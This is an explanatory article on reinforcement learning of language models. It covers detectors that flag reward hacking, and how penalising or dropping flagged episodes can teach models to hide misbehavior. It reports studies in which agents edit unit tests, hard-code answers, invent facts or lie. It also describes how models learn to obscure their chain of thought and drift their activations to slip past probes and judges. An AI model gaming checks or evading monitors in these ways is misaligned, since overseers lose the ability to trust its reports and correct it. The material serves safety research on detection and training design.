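# Responding to detected AI misbehavior without training the model to hide it

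## What a detector is, and what training does with its verdict

Reinforcement learning is one of the later stages of training a large language model. The model attempts tasks, a program or another model scores the attempts, and the training software adjusts the model to make high-scoring attempts more likely. The model sometimes gets its score by cheating, deceiving whoever reads the result, or breaking a rule in its instructions, so developers use detectors to check its work. A detector is anything that judges whether a model misbehaved (the term in many papers is "monitor"), and a flag is its verdict that a particular attempt contains misbehavior.

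When a detector flags misbehavior, the developer has to decide how to respond. Using the flag as a penalty in training may make the model cheat less. It may also lead to concealment, where the misbehavior continues in a form the detector no longer flags. Both can happen because of how training converts scores into changes in the model.

### The training loop

Training takes place in environments. An environment consists of a task, its files and tools, and a verifier, which is the code or judge that scores each attempt and determines its reward. In a coding environment, the task might be to repair a small program. The verifier is then usually a set of unit tests, which are short programs that run the repaired code on chosen inputs and compare its output with the expected output. One attempt, from the prompt to the final output, is called an episode (or "rollout"). In a long episode, the model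 may write out its reasoning, known as its chain of thought, then open files, edit them, run them and reason again before it submits a result.

*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the algorithm behind much of the research on this subject. The software samples a group of episodes for the same task, which differ because a language model picks its words partly at random. The verifier scores each episode. The software then changes the model's parameters to make the better-scored episodes more probable and the worse-scored ones less probable, and repeats the process with the changed model. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes GRPO as fast becoming the standard for training agents, which are models that act through tools over many steps.

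Shen, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization*, derive this kind of update from a single objective, J, the average reward over the episodes that the model is likely to produce. The direction in which the parameters should move is

gradient of J = average over sampled episodes of [reward × gradient of log-probability of the episode].

Reward enters this formula as a bare number, and nothing in it depends on how the episode earned that number. Raw rewards make noisy weights, however, so practical methods replace them with an advantage, which is positive when an attempt did better than the model's average and negative when it did worse. GRPO estimates the average from the group itself:

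advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation.

For example, a model might make four attempts at one hard programming task. Three are honest and fail, so each gets a reward of 0. The fourth exploits a gap in the tests and gets a reward of 1. The mean reward is 0.25, and the population standard deviation is about 0.433. Each attempt's advantage is its reward minus the mean, divided by the standard deviation, which is about +1.73 for the exploit and −0.58 for each honest attempt. The update therefore makes the exploit more likely and all three honest attempts less likely.

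The exact figures depend on how the algorithm normalizes rewards, but their signs do not. The example divides by the group size when computing the standard deviation, as does *Blockwise Advantage Estimation for Multi-Objective RL with Verifiable Rewards* (2026); dividing by one less would give +1.5 and −0.5. *Supervised Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that Dr. GRPO, a variant of the algorithm, does not divide by the standard deviation at all. The example would then give +0.75 and −0.25.

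Two details of the method matter for concealment. *DeepSeekMath* gives every token (a word or piece of a word) in an episode the same advantage when the reward comes only at the end. Training therefore reinforces the reasoning that led to the exploit as much as the exploit itself, and discourages the reasoning in the honest failures along with the failures. The method also clips the size of each update and penalizes the model for drifting away from a reference copy, which limits how fast the model changes, whatever behavior it is learning.

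An attempt's advantage also depends on the other attempts in its group. If one of the honest attempts had solved the task, the rewards would be 1, 1, 0 and 0, and the exploit and the real solution would each get an advantage of +1. If all four attempts use the exploit, all four earn 1, every advantage is zero, and the task does not push the model back towards honest work. Exploits should therefore take hold most easily on hard tasks, where honest successes are rare. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, found this pattern when they trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on coding tasks with a known loophole and no detector. On a set where the model could solve about 20% of the tasks at the start, every run ended with the model exploiting the loophole. That happened in 60% of runs on an easier set, where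 the model could solve 49% at the start.

### Reward hacking

Reward hacking means earning high reward without doing what the task's designer wanted. Suppose an agent is given a small body of code in which some unit tests fail, and is told to make them pass. It can repair the code, or it can change the tests so that they pass no matter what the code does. A verifier that only counts passing tests gives both solutions full reward. Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, trained an agent at OpenAI in environments like this. The prompt forbade editing the tests, but the software allowed it. The agent soon learned that changing the tests was easier than repairing the code, and the share of solutions that did so rose steadily through training. In a separate run with what was then OpenAI's most advanced model,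 two general exploits spread to nearly every training environment before the team fixed the flaws that allowed them.

*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) attributes reward hacking to the gap between the true objective, which developers cannot observe directly, and the proxy reward, which they can compute. Reward hacking occurs when training shifts the model towards outputs that raise the proxy reward but do worse on the true objective. Some proxies are easier to exploit than others. DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a large training run of 10,400 steps, with 512 episodes per step and 16 attempts per question. The developers scored reasoning tasks with fixed rules and predefined test cases because they had seen models exploit learned reward models in large-scale training. But a test suite is still a proxy, since it covers only the cases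 that somebody wrote down.

*Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) measured how often such suites fall short. It took 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of software repairs, and had a language model search for patches that passed the tests but behaved differently from the reference solution. Claude Sonnet 4 found such a patch for 22.4% of the tasks, and the newer Claude Sonnet 5.5 found one for 57.8%. The tests were the same in both cases, so a verifier that looks sound against one model may not be sound against its successor. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), a post by METR, an organisation that evaluates frontier models, reports that models that exploited METR's scoring code could show that they knew the behavior went against the user's intentions, and disavowed cheating when asked. This suggests that the problem is not mainly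 misunderstanding.

Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, an overview from the advocacy and research institute MIRI, calls it almost tautological that successful cheating in training strengthens the tendency to cheat. The size of the effect is less obvious. Lu, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Online Environment Repair for Coding Agents*, trained Qwen3-4B for 160 steps on 256 exploitable coding tasks without any countermeasure. Little changed for about 50 steps, but in the last ten, about 66% of episodes were reward hacks. A run with a stronger penalty for drifting from the reference copy ended at a similar rate, 67%. In the first run, the share of exploits on 120 tasks outside the training set rose from zero to 83%, while the share of single attempts that truly solved the task barely moved, from 9.1% to 9.5%. The model had seen examples of hacking beforehand, so the run is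 weak evidence of how readily an exploit first appears. It does show how fast training can spread an exploit already within the model's reach, and how little real skill may come with the higher score.

### Kinds of detector and their errors

A detector's recall is the share of misbehaving episodes it flags, and its false-positive rate is the share of honest episodes it flags. Most detectors produce a score, and the developer picks the threshold above which the detector flags an episode. A lower threshold flags more misbehavior but also more honest episodes. Wong and colleagues set their threshold to flag 5% of honest examples in a validation set. Their training used 256 episodes per step, so at that rate a step with no cheating would yield about 13 false flags. If one episode in a hundred were a reward hack, false flags would outnumber true ones by about five to one even with perfect recall.

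The most common kind of detector is a transcript judge, a language model that reads the record of an episode and decides whether it contains misbehavior. Baker and colleagues prompted GPT-4o, a weaker model than the agent it judged, to look for signs that the agent had bypassed the tests. The judge caught 95% of the episodes that used the two widespread exploits when it read the whole record, including the chain of thought, but 60% when it read only the actions and final outputs. Much of the evidence was therefore in the agent's reasoning, which is useful as long as it stays candid. The researchers could score the judge only against exploits that a simple text search could find afterwards. Their estimates of precision, the share of flags that are correct, are therefore rough (77% with the reasoning and 81% without), because a flag on any other genuine exploit counted as an error.

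An activation probe is a small classifier that reads a language model's activations, the numbers the model computes at every layer as it processes text, and returns a score for, say, dishonesty. It takes little compute and does not rely on the model's written output, but its performance depends on the examples it was trained on. Wong and colleagues trained probes on data from outside the environments they wanted to watch, as a developer who does not yet know the exploit would have to do. In one of those environments, the model wrote short biographies and could gain reward by inventing facts. The probe's recall was 68% on its training data but only about 30% on the invented facts that emerged during reinforcement learning. Recall measured before reinforcement learning therefore does not guarantee similar recall once the model starts to change.

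With code there is a third option, an execution check, which runs the submitted program and examines the result. In a simple version, Baker and colleagues undid every change the agent had made to the tests, reran them, and counted the episode as cheating if the code had passed before and now failed. This check ignores everything the agent wrote about its intentions. It also misses any exploit that doesn't change the tests, as the researchers acknowledge. Lu and colleagues combine several checks. They look for edits to protected files and interference with the scoring, trace which data the program reads while the tests run, and rerun the code in a clean copy of the environment. Where the tests are sparse, they generate new inputs and compare the answers of different attempts that all passed; a disagreement means that at least one attempt is wrong. Such checks can still misfire, for instance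 by flagging an honest program that opened a data file for an ordinary reason, and they can't be used for tasks like medical advice, where there is nothing to execute.

### From a flag to a response

Suppose a developer gives every flagged episode a reward of zero, and another group of four episodes contains two honest failures, one exploit that the detector flags and one that it misses. The rewards are 0, 0, 0 and 1. The missed exploit gets an advantage of +1.73, and the flagged exploit gets −0.58, the same as the honest failures. If the detector missed the exploit by pure chance, the model learns from the miss only that exploits sometimes get rewarded. If some feature of the episode made a flag less likely, the update makes both that feature and the exploit more common. The two cases look alike from the outside at first, because the number of flags falls in both. In their experiments with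 penalties, Baker and colleagues saw improvement under light training pressure and concealment under heavier pressure.

So a falling flag rate isn't enough to show whether a response reduced the misbehavior or only made the detector flag it less often. Which of these happens depends largely on where the response acts. Lu and colleagues distinguish three places within training: the reward, the training data and the environment.

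A developer can change the reward by penalising flagged episodes, as in the example, or screen the data by leaving those episodes out of the update without penalising them. Before doing either, the developer can check whether the flag is correct and whether the proposed remedy would work. Developers can also change the environment by closing loopholes before training starts or resumes. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026) defines a verifier as hackable if an agent can reach the target reward without satisfying the instruction, and the repair removes that possibility while still allowing legitimate solutions. Developers can also repair tasks while training continues, so that an exploit stops earning reward soon after it appears.

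Other responses lie outside this scheme. A developer can ask the model for a confession, a separate report on where it failed to comply that is rewarded only for honesty. Latent adversarial training pushes the model's internal activations towards bad behavior and trains it to behave well anyway. A release gate uses the detector only after training, to decide whether to deploy, restrict or withhold the model. After any of these, the developer still has to test for concealment, preferably with a held-out detector, one whose verdicts have not influenced training or the choice between training runs.

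## What happens when flagged behavior is penalised or dropped

The most direct response to a flag is to give the episode zero reward. The training software multiplies the verifier's reward by (1 − flag), where the flag is 1 if the detector reports misbehavior and 0 otherwise.

### The incentive to conceal

Suppose the model uses an exploit in a share x of its episodes. The exploit always passes the tests, and the detector flags it with probability p. In the other episodes the model works honestly and solves the task with probability s, and the detector wrongly flags a share q of those solutions. The average reward is

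J = x(1 − p) + (1 − x) × s(1 − q).

Training changes the model in ways that raise J. Using the exploit less often raises J only if an honest attempt earns more reward on average than an exploit, which requires s(1 − q) > 1 − p. If the model can solve a task 20% of the time (s = 0.2) and q is 5%, an honest attempt earns 0.19 on average, so the detector has to catch more than 81% of exploits for honest attempts to earn more.

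Any change that makes the detector less likely to flag the exploit raises J, whether or not the exploit becomes rarer. That gain is proportional to x, so the pressure to conceal the exploit lasts as long as the model keeps using it. A penalty works if the exploit disappears before the model stumbles on a version that the detector tends to miss. Honest episodes also earn more when q falls, so even a model that never cheats can learn to lower the detector's score.

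### A penalty on the chain of thought

Baker and colleagues trained an agent on this kind of reward. To earn it, the agent had to pass all the unit tests, and a GPT-4o judge had to find no sign of cheating in its chain of thought. The judge read only the reasoning, not the actions, so that the team could isolate the penalty's effect on the reasoning. They trained a second agent in the same environments without the penalty. They measured cheating in both agents independently of the judge, by restoring the original tests and rerunning them.

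The unpenalised agent cheated openly, and about halfway through training the judge's recall was close to 100%. The penalised agent solved more tasks honestly and cheated less overall. But it still cheated at a substantial rate, and the judge's recall on that cheating fell to almost zero. Without the restored tests, the team would have thought the agent had stopped cheating.

The researchers also used the judge to filter the output of trained agents, drawing up to 32 attempts at a task until the judge accepted one. Early in training, the penalised agent produced more genuine solutions than the filtered unpenalised agent and no more cheating. About a quarter of the way through, the share of accepted solutions that cheated began to climb quickly for the penalised agent but stayed low for the unpenalised one. However, by mid-training the unpenalised agent often failed to produce an attempt the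 judge accepted in 32 tries.

In principle, a developer could get the early benefit and then stop, but choosing when to stop requires a measure of cheating that doesn't depend on the judge, and most kinds of misbehavior have no such measure. Baker and colleagues therefore advise developers to keep strong training pressure off the chain of thought, and to accept somewhat weaker or more expensive models so that they can still read it. They point out that repairing only the environments the judge flags also applies slight pressure of the same kind, because the exploits it misses keep earning reward, though they had found no evidence of this effect.

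The exploit in this experiment was simple enough for the agent to carry out without reasoning about it, and the researchers acknowledge that it could be concealed only because the judge couldn't see the agent's actions. The experiment therefore shows that a penalty can stop a model's reasoning from reflecting its behavior. It doesn't show whether a model can also hide the behavior from a detector that reads the finished work.

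### Penalties on the finished answer

Wong and colleagues studied this question in Qwen3-4B, which they trained without a chain of thought, so their detectors used either the answer or the model's activations. They built three environments. In the first, the model solved programming problems and could replace the tests with its own. In the second, it answered patients' medical questions, half of which hinted at a wrong diagnosis. Matching a physician's answer earned a reward of 1.0, but a wrong answer that agreed with the patient still earned 0.5. In the third, it wrote short biographies, and the reward gave double weight to the amount of detail, so the model could raise its reward by inventing facts. The researchers did not prompt or fine-tune the model to cheat beforehand. They repeated each configuration with ten random seeds because runs that differ only in their seed can produce very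 different results.

Most of the analysis concerns the coding environment, where a solution earned 3.0 for passing all the tests and 0.5 for compiling, and lost 3.0 whenever the detector flagged it. One detector was a probe trained on examples of deception from unrelated sources, and the other was a judge, Qwen3-235B, prompted with a general description of reward hacking. Most runs still ended in reward hacking under either penalty. The penalised models also learned little programming. They finished slightly better than the untrained model when the judge was the detector, and slightly worse when the probe was.

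To find out how the probe failed, Wong and colleagues scored the same text twice, once using the trained model's activations and once using the original model's. The difference between the two scores measures representation drift. A low score even with the original activations means the text is of a type that the probe would have missed from the start. In every run with a probe penalty, the model first moved to exploits of that type. Representation drift followed after hacking had become common, and was concentrated around the layer that the probe read. With scores ranging from 0 to 1, the drift averaged −0.24 (95% confidence interval −0.37 to −0.12). Evaluating only the final model would not have revealed this order, and the whole failure might have been attributed to changed activations.

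A better probe, trained on hacks from three earlier runs in the same environment, gave a more worrying result. When the researchers repeated those three runs with the new probe as a penalty, no hacking broke out and no drift appeared. With seven new seeds, the probe still suppressed hacking, but drift reached −0.32, as large as with the weaker probe. The outputs looked like a success even though the probe was becoming less able to detect hacking.

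In one run, the probe had a low threshold and at first flagged about 60% of episodes, all of them honest. The model never hacked, but over 400 steps the flags fell to almost none as its activations drifted. Wong and colleagues then tested the probe on a stored set of hacks and found that its recall had dropped from 89% to 48%. The drift comes from the pressure on honest episodes in the formula above. This is a single run, but a developer who looked only at the model's answers would have found nothing wrong.

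The judge did no better, and its accuracy fell by 43% on three of the runs that trained against it. Three judges that had played no part in training also lost accuracy on the same episodes, by 34% for DeepSeek V4 Flash, 33% for Kimi K2.5 and 30% for GLM 5.1. The intervals are wide (12% to 48% for GLM 5.1), and Wong and colleagues acknowledge that stronger judges or better prompts might have remained accurate. Still, using a different language model as the judge does not by itself provide an independent check.

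A judge's accuracy before training did not reliably predict how well it held up during training. On a fixed validation set, Qwen3-235B and GLM 5.1 had accuracies of 86% and 85%, and both had a recall of 67%. However, the model trained with a GLM 5.1 penalty solved 19.4% of test problems, compared with 12.7% for the model trained with a Qwen3-235B penalty. Letting the judges reason before giving a verdict helped Qwen3-235B but made GLM 5.1 worse.

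### How much detection is enough

The rewards in the coding environment make it possible to work out when hacking pays. A successful hack earns 0.5 for compiling and 3.0 for passing, and loses 3.0 each time the detector catches it. At 90% detection, its expected reward is

0.5 + 3.0 − 0.9 × 3.0 = 0.8.

Wong and colleagues put the value of an honest attempt at about 1.25. That figure fits a model that solves 35% of problems, roughly the rate when hacking breaks out, and a detector that wrongly flags 10% of honest attempts:

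0.5 + 0.35 × 3.0 − 0.1 × 3.0 = 1.25.

Honesty therefore earns more than hacking at 90% detection. At 75%, a hack earns an average of 3.5 − 0.75 × 3.0 = 1.25, the same as honesty, and below 75% hacking earns more. A detector that starts at 90% falls to 75% if it loses a sixth of its recall during training.

The threshold moves with the difficulty of the tasks and the size of the penalty. If the detector wrongly flags 10% of honest attempts throughout, the same arithmetic gives:

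| Share of problems solved honestly | Penalty per flag | Honest attempt earns | Hacking pays if detection is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35% | 3.0 | 1.25 | 75% |
| 20% | 3.0 | 0.80 | 90% |
| 35% | 6.0 | 0.95 | 42.5% |
| 20% | 6.0 | 0.50 | 50% |

The 20% rows matter because Qwen3-4B started at about 20% on these problems. So at the start of training, even 90% detection with the standard penalty only lowers the expected reward for hacking to that of honest work. Doubling the penalty allows a much weaker detector to be enough, but it also doubles what the model gains from each flag it avoids.

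All of this assumes that the detector's misses are random. Wong and colleagues simulated such detectors by randomly flipping some of the true labels. Those with 90% and even 70% accuracy did as well as or better than the real probe and judge, both at suppressing hacking and at preserving programming skill. The 70% result is striking because that detector wrongly flags 30% of honest attempts, so an honest attempt earns only 0.65 while a hack earns 1.4, which should favor hacking. But its mistakes are random, so the model can't lower its chance of being caught by changing how it cheats. A real detector makes the same mistakes repeatedly, so training reinforces the hacks it misses. Before using a detector as a penalty, a developer would learn more from how its errors cluster than from its average accuracy.

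### Strong and weak penalties

Wong and colleagues next varied how much the detector contributed to the reward. They tried penalties from half to twice the reward for passing, raised or lowered the detector's threshold, and tested a penalty that grew with the detector's score. For each configuration, they calculated the average penalty in the first 20 steps, before hacking emerged, as a fraction of the rest of the reward.

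Runs ended in hacking less often when this fraction was larger (correlation −0.65). With probes, a larger fraction also went with more representation drift, but the correlation was much weaker (−0.24). Squaring these figures suggests that the strength of the signal accounts for about 42% of the variation in hacking and about 6% of the variation in drift. The evidence that strong penalties suppress hacking is considerably better than the evidence that they damage the probe more than moderate ones do.

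Weak penalties failed to stop hacking. When the penalty was small or the detector rarely fired, the model hacked without hiding it and took the occasional penalty. A graded penalty at twice the reward for passing made 40% of runs collapse, meaning that the model stopped solving problems and settled on worthless answers that the probe scored low. The researchers count these runs as evasion because drift in the collapsed probe runs averaged −0.62. They show what can happen when avoiding flags becomes worth more than doing the task, though collapse was rare overall, occurring in 12 of 670 training runs, including two with other causes.

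### Leaving flagged episodes out

Under screening, the software calculates advantages from the unflagged episodes only, so a flagged exploit does not directly become more or less likely. This weakens the incentive to conceal but does not remove it. In the earlier group of two honest failures, one flagged exploit and one missed exploit, the rewards left after screening are 0, 0 and 1. The missed exploit gets an advantage of about +1.41 and the honest failures get −0.71, so training still reinforces the exploit that escaped the detector.

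In Wong and colleagues' experiments, screening with probes eliminated representation drift, but hacking continued through exploits of the type that the probe had missed from the start. Screening with judges brought no benefit.

Screening can fail even with a perfect detector. When the researchers screened with the true labels, no episode counted as a reward hack entered the update, but hacking still emerged in four of ten runs. They counted an episode as a hack only if the model replaced the tests, passed its own tests and did not solve the problem correctly. Episodes in which the model tried and failed to replace the tests, or replaced them and also solved the problem, stayed in training. Training on these episodes made the model replace tests more often, and full hacks increased too. Unlike a penalty, screening gives the model no reason to avoid a hack, because it only withholds the reward.

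When screening, it is better to drop too many episodes than too few. In the medical environment, Wong and colleagues lowered the probe's threshold until its recall on a validation set rose from 18% to 75%, which also raised the share of honest answers it flagged from 10% to 48%. Combined with screening and easier questions, the lower threshold cut reward hacking by 22.4 points, to the level of models trained without the loophole, and reduced medical accuracy by only 1.2 points. The approach worked less well on biographies, where the improved probe reduced hacking by 9 points and screening did slightly worse than a penalty. A stronger judge with a lower threshold, used as a penalty, reduced hacking by 86.2 points in the same environment. Dropping many honest episodes also shrinks the batch, so any exploit that goes undetected has more influence on the update.

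### An earlier benchmark that favored penalties

A preliminary benchmark by Wong and collaborators from December 2025 seems to point the other way. It used the same model and an earlier version of the coding environment, with three seeds per intervention. Penalties based on the true labels kept hacking near zero, while screening with the same labels let it rise to 0.9%. A probe penalty stopped hacking in all three runs, although the probe classified only about 80% of training episodes correctly. Screening failed in one of three runs with the same probe and in two of three with a Claude Haiku 4.5 judge. Across the benchmark, hacking exceeded 20% in four screening runs and one penalty run. An intermediate paper, *Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions*, added the medical environment and also reported encouraging results. Its best interventions matched the performance of models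 trained without the loophole, with no significant increase in hacking.

Much of the disagreement between the studies comes from how their probes were trained. The December probe was trained on hacks of problems like those in the model's training, whereas the probe that failed in the later study was trained only on unrelated examples of deception. When the later study used a probe trained on hacks from its own environment, that probe also suppressed hacking. A developer who already knows the exploit can build such a probe, but could often fix the environment instead.

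The later study also took more measurements, trained for 400 steps instead of 200, and used ten seeds. The number of seeds matters when most runs either stay clean or fail completely. The December team saw the detectors' accuracy drop by about 16 points in runs that hacked, but had too few runs to tell whether the model had learned to evade the detectors. They did not report representation drift, so their clean probe runs could have contained the same hidden change that later appeared with new seeds.

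Both studies found that a penalty suppresses hacking more reliably than screening does, though their recommendations differ. The later study recommends screening with probes because it also considered damage to the detector, which only screening avoided. The choice therefore depends on whether the developer needs the probe again after training. A probe that will also inform the release decision is worth protecting, even if the developer then has to deal with some hacking by other means.

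### When penalties have produced honesty

*Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (Cundy and Gleave, 2025) gives the most detailed account of when a penalty leads to honesty. Cundy and Gleave built a dataset of about 65,000 questions, each with a truthful and a deceptive answer. They trained a probe to detect lies on 5% of the dataset and used it to help label the rest. They scored an undetected lie 2, the truth 1 and a detected lie −1, which imitates a human rater who prefers a pleasant falsehood unless something alerts them to it. They then trained Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, on these preferences.

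With GRPO, how often the trained model lied depended sharply on the probe's recall. Lies made up 8% of its answers when recall was 95%, and 93% when recall was 57%. The jump came at a recall of roughly 70 to 75%, below which more than 85% of answers were lies.

This agrees with the 75% threshold in the coding example only by coincidence. With Cundy and Gleave's rewards, a lie that the probe catches with probability d earns 2 − 3d on average, which exceeds the reward for the truth only if d is below one third. If the probe's misses had been random, honesty should have earned more reward than lying at 60% recall. It didn't, because GRPO lets the model try many answers and reinforces the lies that the probe misses, so the probe's average recall soon no longer applies to the lies the model tells.

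A strong penalty for departing from the reference copy of the model, known as a KL penalty, also favored honesty. At about 70% detector recall, a weak KL penalty produced undetected lies in around 90% of answers, while a strong one brought deception close to zero. At about 90% recall, the strength of the penalty mattered much less. Weak penalties were those with a coefficient below 0.05, and Wong and colleagues trained with 0.001. The two set-ups use different reward scales, so these coefficients are not directly comparable. However, low KL coefficients are common in training reasoning models, and Cundy and Gleave doubt that their strong setting is practical for frontier models.

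Less exploration also helped keep deception low. Direct preference optimization (DPO) learns from a fixed collection of answer pairs instead of the model's own attempts, so the model had no chance to try variations and see which ones escaped the probe. DPO kept deception below 25% at realistic levels of probe recall, and deception rose gradually as the probe got worse. Limiting exploration is of limited use to someone training an agent by reinforcement learning, which relies on the model trying things out.

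Cundy and Gleave also found that the model only partly concealed its lies from the probe. Many lies that scored below the threshold used in training still scored well above honest answers. A lower threshold would have caught them, but it would also have flagged more honest answers. The probe always read the original model's activations, which rules out representation drift, so the study covers only evasion through the text. It used one dataset and a model that earlier training had already made fairly honest.

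*The Obfuscation Atlas* (Taufeeque and colleagues, 2026) studies probes used during reinforcement learning on code. As Wong and colleagues summarise it, penalties and training directly through the probe's gradient can each lead to honesty or evasion. In Wong and colleagues' own runs, an ordinary penalty, which only lowers the model's reward, was enough to cause representation drift, and they present this as contrary to the earlier finding. The results may differ because their model discovered its exploits without priming, while earlier studies used prompts, fine-tuning or length penalties to encourage hacking.

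*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) found that, in a large model, penalties based on the true labels were effective at keeping reward hacking from spreading into broader misalignment. True labels leave no undetected hacks for the model to exploit, so this result supports penalising hacks that a developer can identify with certainty, but is little evidence about penalties from a fallible detector. *When Reward Hacking Rebounds* (Wu and a co-author, 2026) found that a penalty built into the advantage suppressed hacking more robustly than steering the model's activations while it generates text. That comparison doesn't show whether a detector still works afterwards.

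## Checking a flag and judging a proposed response

Penalties and screening apply to every episode the detector flags, including honest ones. Before changing a training run, a developer therefore needs to know how many flags are correct and what caused the real cases of misbehavior. It is worth asking what a proposed response would teach the model only after those questions are answered.

### How many flags are right

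Suppose a run produces 10,000 episodes and the model misbehaves in 1% of them. The detector has a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 5%. It flags 90 of the 100 bad episodes and 495 of the 9,900 honest ones, so only 90 of its 585 flags, about 15%, are right. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of predictive monitoring, gives the general formula. If π is the share of episodes that contain misbehavior,

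precision = π × recall / [π × recall + (1 − π) × false-positive rate].

Test sets often hide this problem because they contain far more misbehavior than real training does. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026), detectors of failed agent runs had a precision of 97 to 99%, but 87% of the runs in the test set were failures. By the paper's calculation, 25% of its combined detector's flags would be correct if 5% of runs failed, and 6% would be correct if 1% of runs failed.

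A false-positive rate can also change from one set of tasks to another. Wong and colleagues set their deception probe to flag 5% of honest examples, but on coding problems it flagged 9.6% of honest answers. With a looser threshold meant to flag 10%, it flagged 39.7%. The table applies the formula to these measured rates.

| Detector | Recall | False-positive rate | Flags that are right if 1% of episodes are bad | If 5% are bad | If 20% are bad |
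|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example | 90% | 5% | 15% | 49% | 82% |
| Combined detector in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* | 63.2% | 10% | 6% | 25% | 61% |
| Probe of Wong and colleagues, strict threshold | 13% | 0.8% | 14% | 46% | 80% |
| Same probe, standard threshold | 51% | 9.6% | 5% | 22% | 57% |
| Same probe, loose threshold | 88% | 39.7% | 2% | 10% | 36% |

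A detector's precision, the share of its flags that are correct, also depends on the kind of honest episodes it checks. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) examined detectors of agents that an attacker had taken over, assuming that 2% of runs were attacks. One detector's precision was 11.7% when all the runs without an attack were ordinary, 7.6% when 27% of them were harder cases, and 3.9% when all of them were. A developer who measures false positives only on easy tasks will therefore trust the flags on hard tasks too much.

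Flags also become less reliable as a response succeeds, because there is less misbehavior left to find. In one run by Lu and colleagues, a judge that read only executable code penalised the model for suspected hacks. Real hacks averaged 0.25% of episodes, and the judge misclassified 5.6% of valid solutions, so it penalised roughly 86 valid solutions for every real hack it caught.

### What settles a case

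A 400-step run with 256 episodes per step produces 102,400 episodes. At the rates in the worked example, the detector would raise about 6,000 flags, too many for anyone to read closely. Reviewing a random sample of 100 flags would estimate the share that are correct to within about seven percentage points. The developer also needs to sample unflagged episodes, since reviewing flags alone can't show what the detector missed. For *EvilGenie*, a benchmark of reward hacking in programming, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) had a person review every case flagged by any of five language-model judges, by hidden tests or by a check for edited test files. They also spot-checked some of the unflagged cases.

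With code, the developer can run the submission alongside a reference solution and compare their behavior. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* did this for 873 patches that had passed their tests and gone into the training data of an open coding agent. In 19.4% of cases, the patch behaved differently from the reference on an input that the task described. A language model reviewed those differences and judged only 6.9% of the 873 patches to be wrong. Most of the other differences were harmless, such as a different ordering or format. The comparison narrows down which patches to review, but someone still has to decide whether a difference matters.

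That decision depends partly on the reviewer. In the same audit, a different model reviewed the cases without seeing the first verdicts. It agreed on 56 of the 60 patches the first reviewer had marked wrong, but marked 32 others wrong too. The rate of wrong patches is 6.4% if both reviewers must agree and 10.5% if either verdict is enough. This range may be too narrow, because all the reviewers were models from one family and no person labeled any of the cases.

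Transcripts can leave out the decisive evidence. *BenchShield* (Zheng, Di and colleagues, 2026) recorded events on the machine that hosts the agent, such as which files reached the scoring step and where the reward came from. With these records, the system was 96% accurate at separating runs that used a loophole from runs that merely had one available, compared with 36% for a detector that had only the transcript. The system can also return "inconclusive" when evidence is missing, and that category is worth keeping for flags that nobody can resolve.

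However, host records can't replace reading the transcript. In one of their examples, an agent downloaded the hidden answers to a data-matching task and submitted them in the required format. The submission was correct, the agent had crossed no technical boundary, and the run earned the same reward as an honest run on the same task. The cheating could be detected only by recognizing what the downloaded files were.

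Asking a second detector helps less when both make the same mistakes, and language models tend to make similar ones. If two detectors with the rates in the worked example made independent errors, 77% of the episodes they both flagged would be bad. But *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (2026) found that its detectors unanimously flagged 3.5% of benign episodes, which the paper treats as a sign of consistency. If 1% of episodes were hacks and the detectors unanimously flagged all of them, only 22% of the unanimous flags would be right.

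In that study, correct verdicts usually pointed to specific code, while some wrong ones relied on what the user or the agent in the transcript thought of the work. It therefore makes sense for reviewers to examine the code and logs before reading any explanation. Human reviewers also disagree with each other. Those who rated transcripts for *PreAct-Bench* on a scale from 0 to 5 reached an average agreement of 0.469, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

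### Finding the cause

When the detector is wrong, the remedy is to fix it or adjust its threshold without changing the model. A flag can also describe an act correctly but suggest the wrong explanation. In six cases, Gabor and colleagues saw Google's Gemini agent delete a test script even though its solution was correct. They attributed this to training that had taught it to clean up its own test files. Hidden tests also produced false flags when an honest solution was too slow or missed an unusual case.

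If the act was real, the next possible cause to check is a loophole in the task. The developer can close the loophole and run the same model again to see whether the behavior stops. Sometimes the task is so poorly built that the model may not have cheated. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* found nine wrong patches in a sample of rewarded attempts from a dataset released by NVIDIA. Two came from tasks whose tests checked only unrelated work, so a patch that did not address the request earned full reward. Repairing the environment is the right response to a loophole, even if only some runs used it.

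Ambiguous instructions need a different fix. Gabor and colleagues identified nine programming problems whose tests rejected some valid answers or contradicted the problem statement. OpenAI's Codex agent hard-coded expected answers in 44% of these problems, compared with 0.7% of the 145 clear ones. The rates for Anthropic's Claude Code were 33% and 2%. Nine problems is a small sample, but the gap is large. In some of the nine, the tests accepted only one arbitrary answer out of several valid ones, so an honest solution had almost no chance of passing and a penalty for cheating would do little good. The developer should instead correct the tests or state what they require.

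The cause may also be a disposition, a tendency that the model carries from one task to another. A single transcript can't establish this. *Misalignment classifiers*, a post on why such detectors are hard to evaluate, points out that a wrong answer could be deception from one agent and an honest mistake from another. The developer has to run the model on other tasks, preferably with several kinds of loophole. Lu and colleagues trained a model without countermeasures, then tested it on two kinds of loophole absent from its training. The model exploited one in 52% of attempts and never exploited the other, so a test with only one of them could have suggested either that the model had a general tendency to exploit loopholes or that it didn't.

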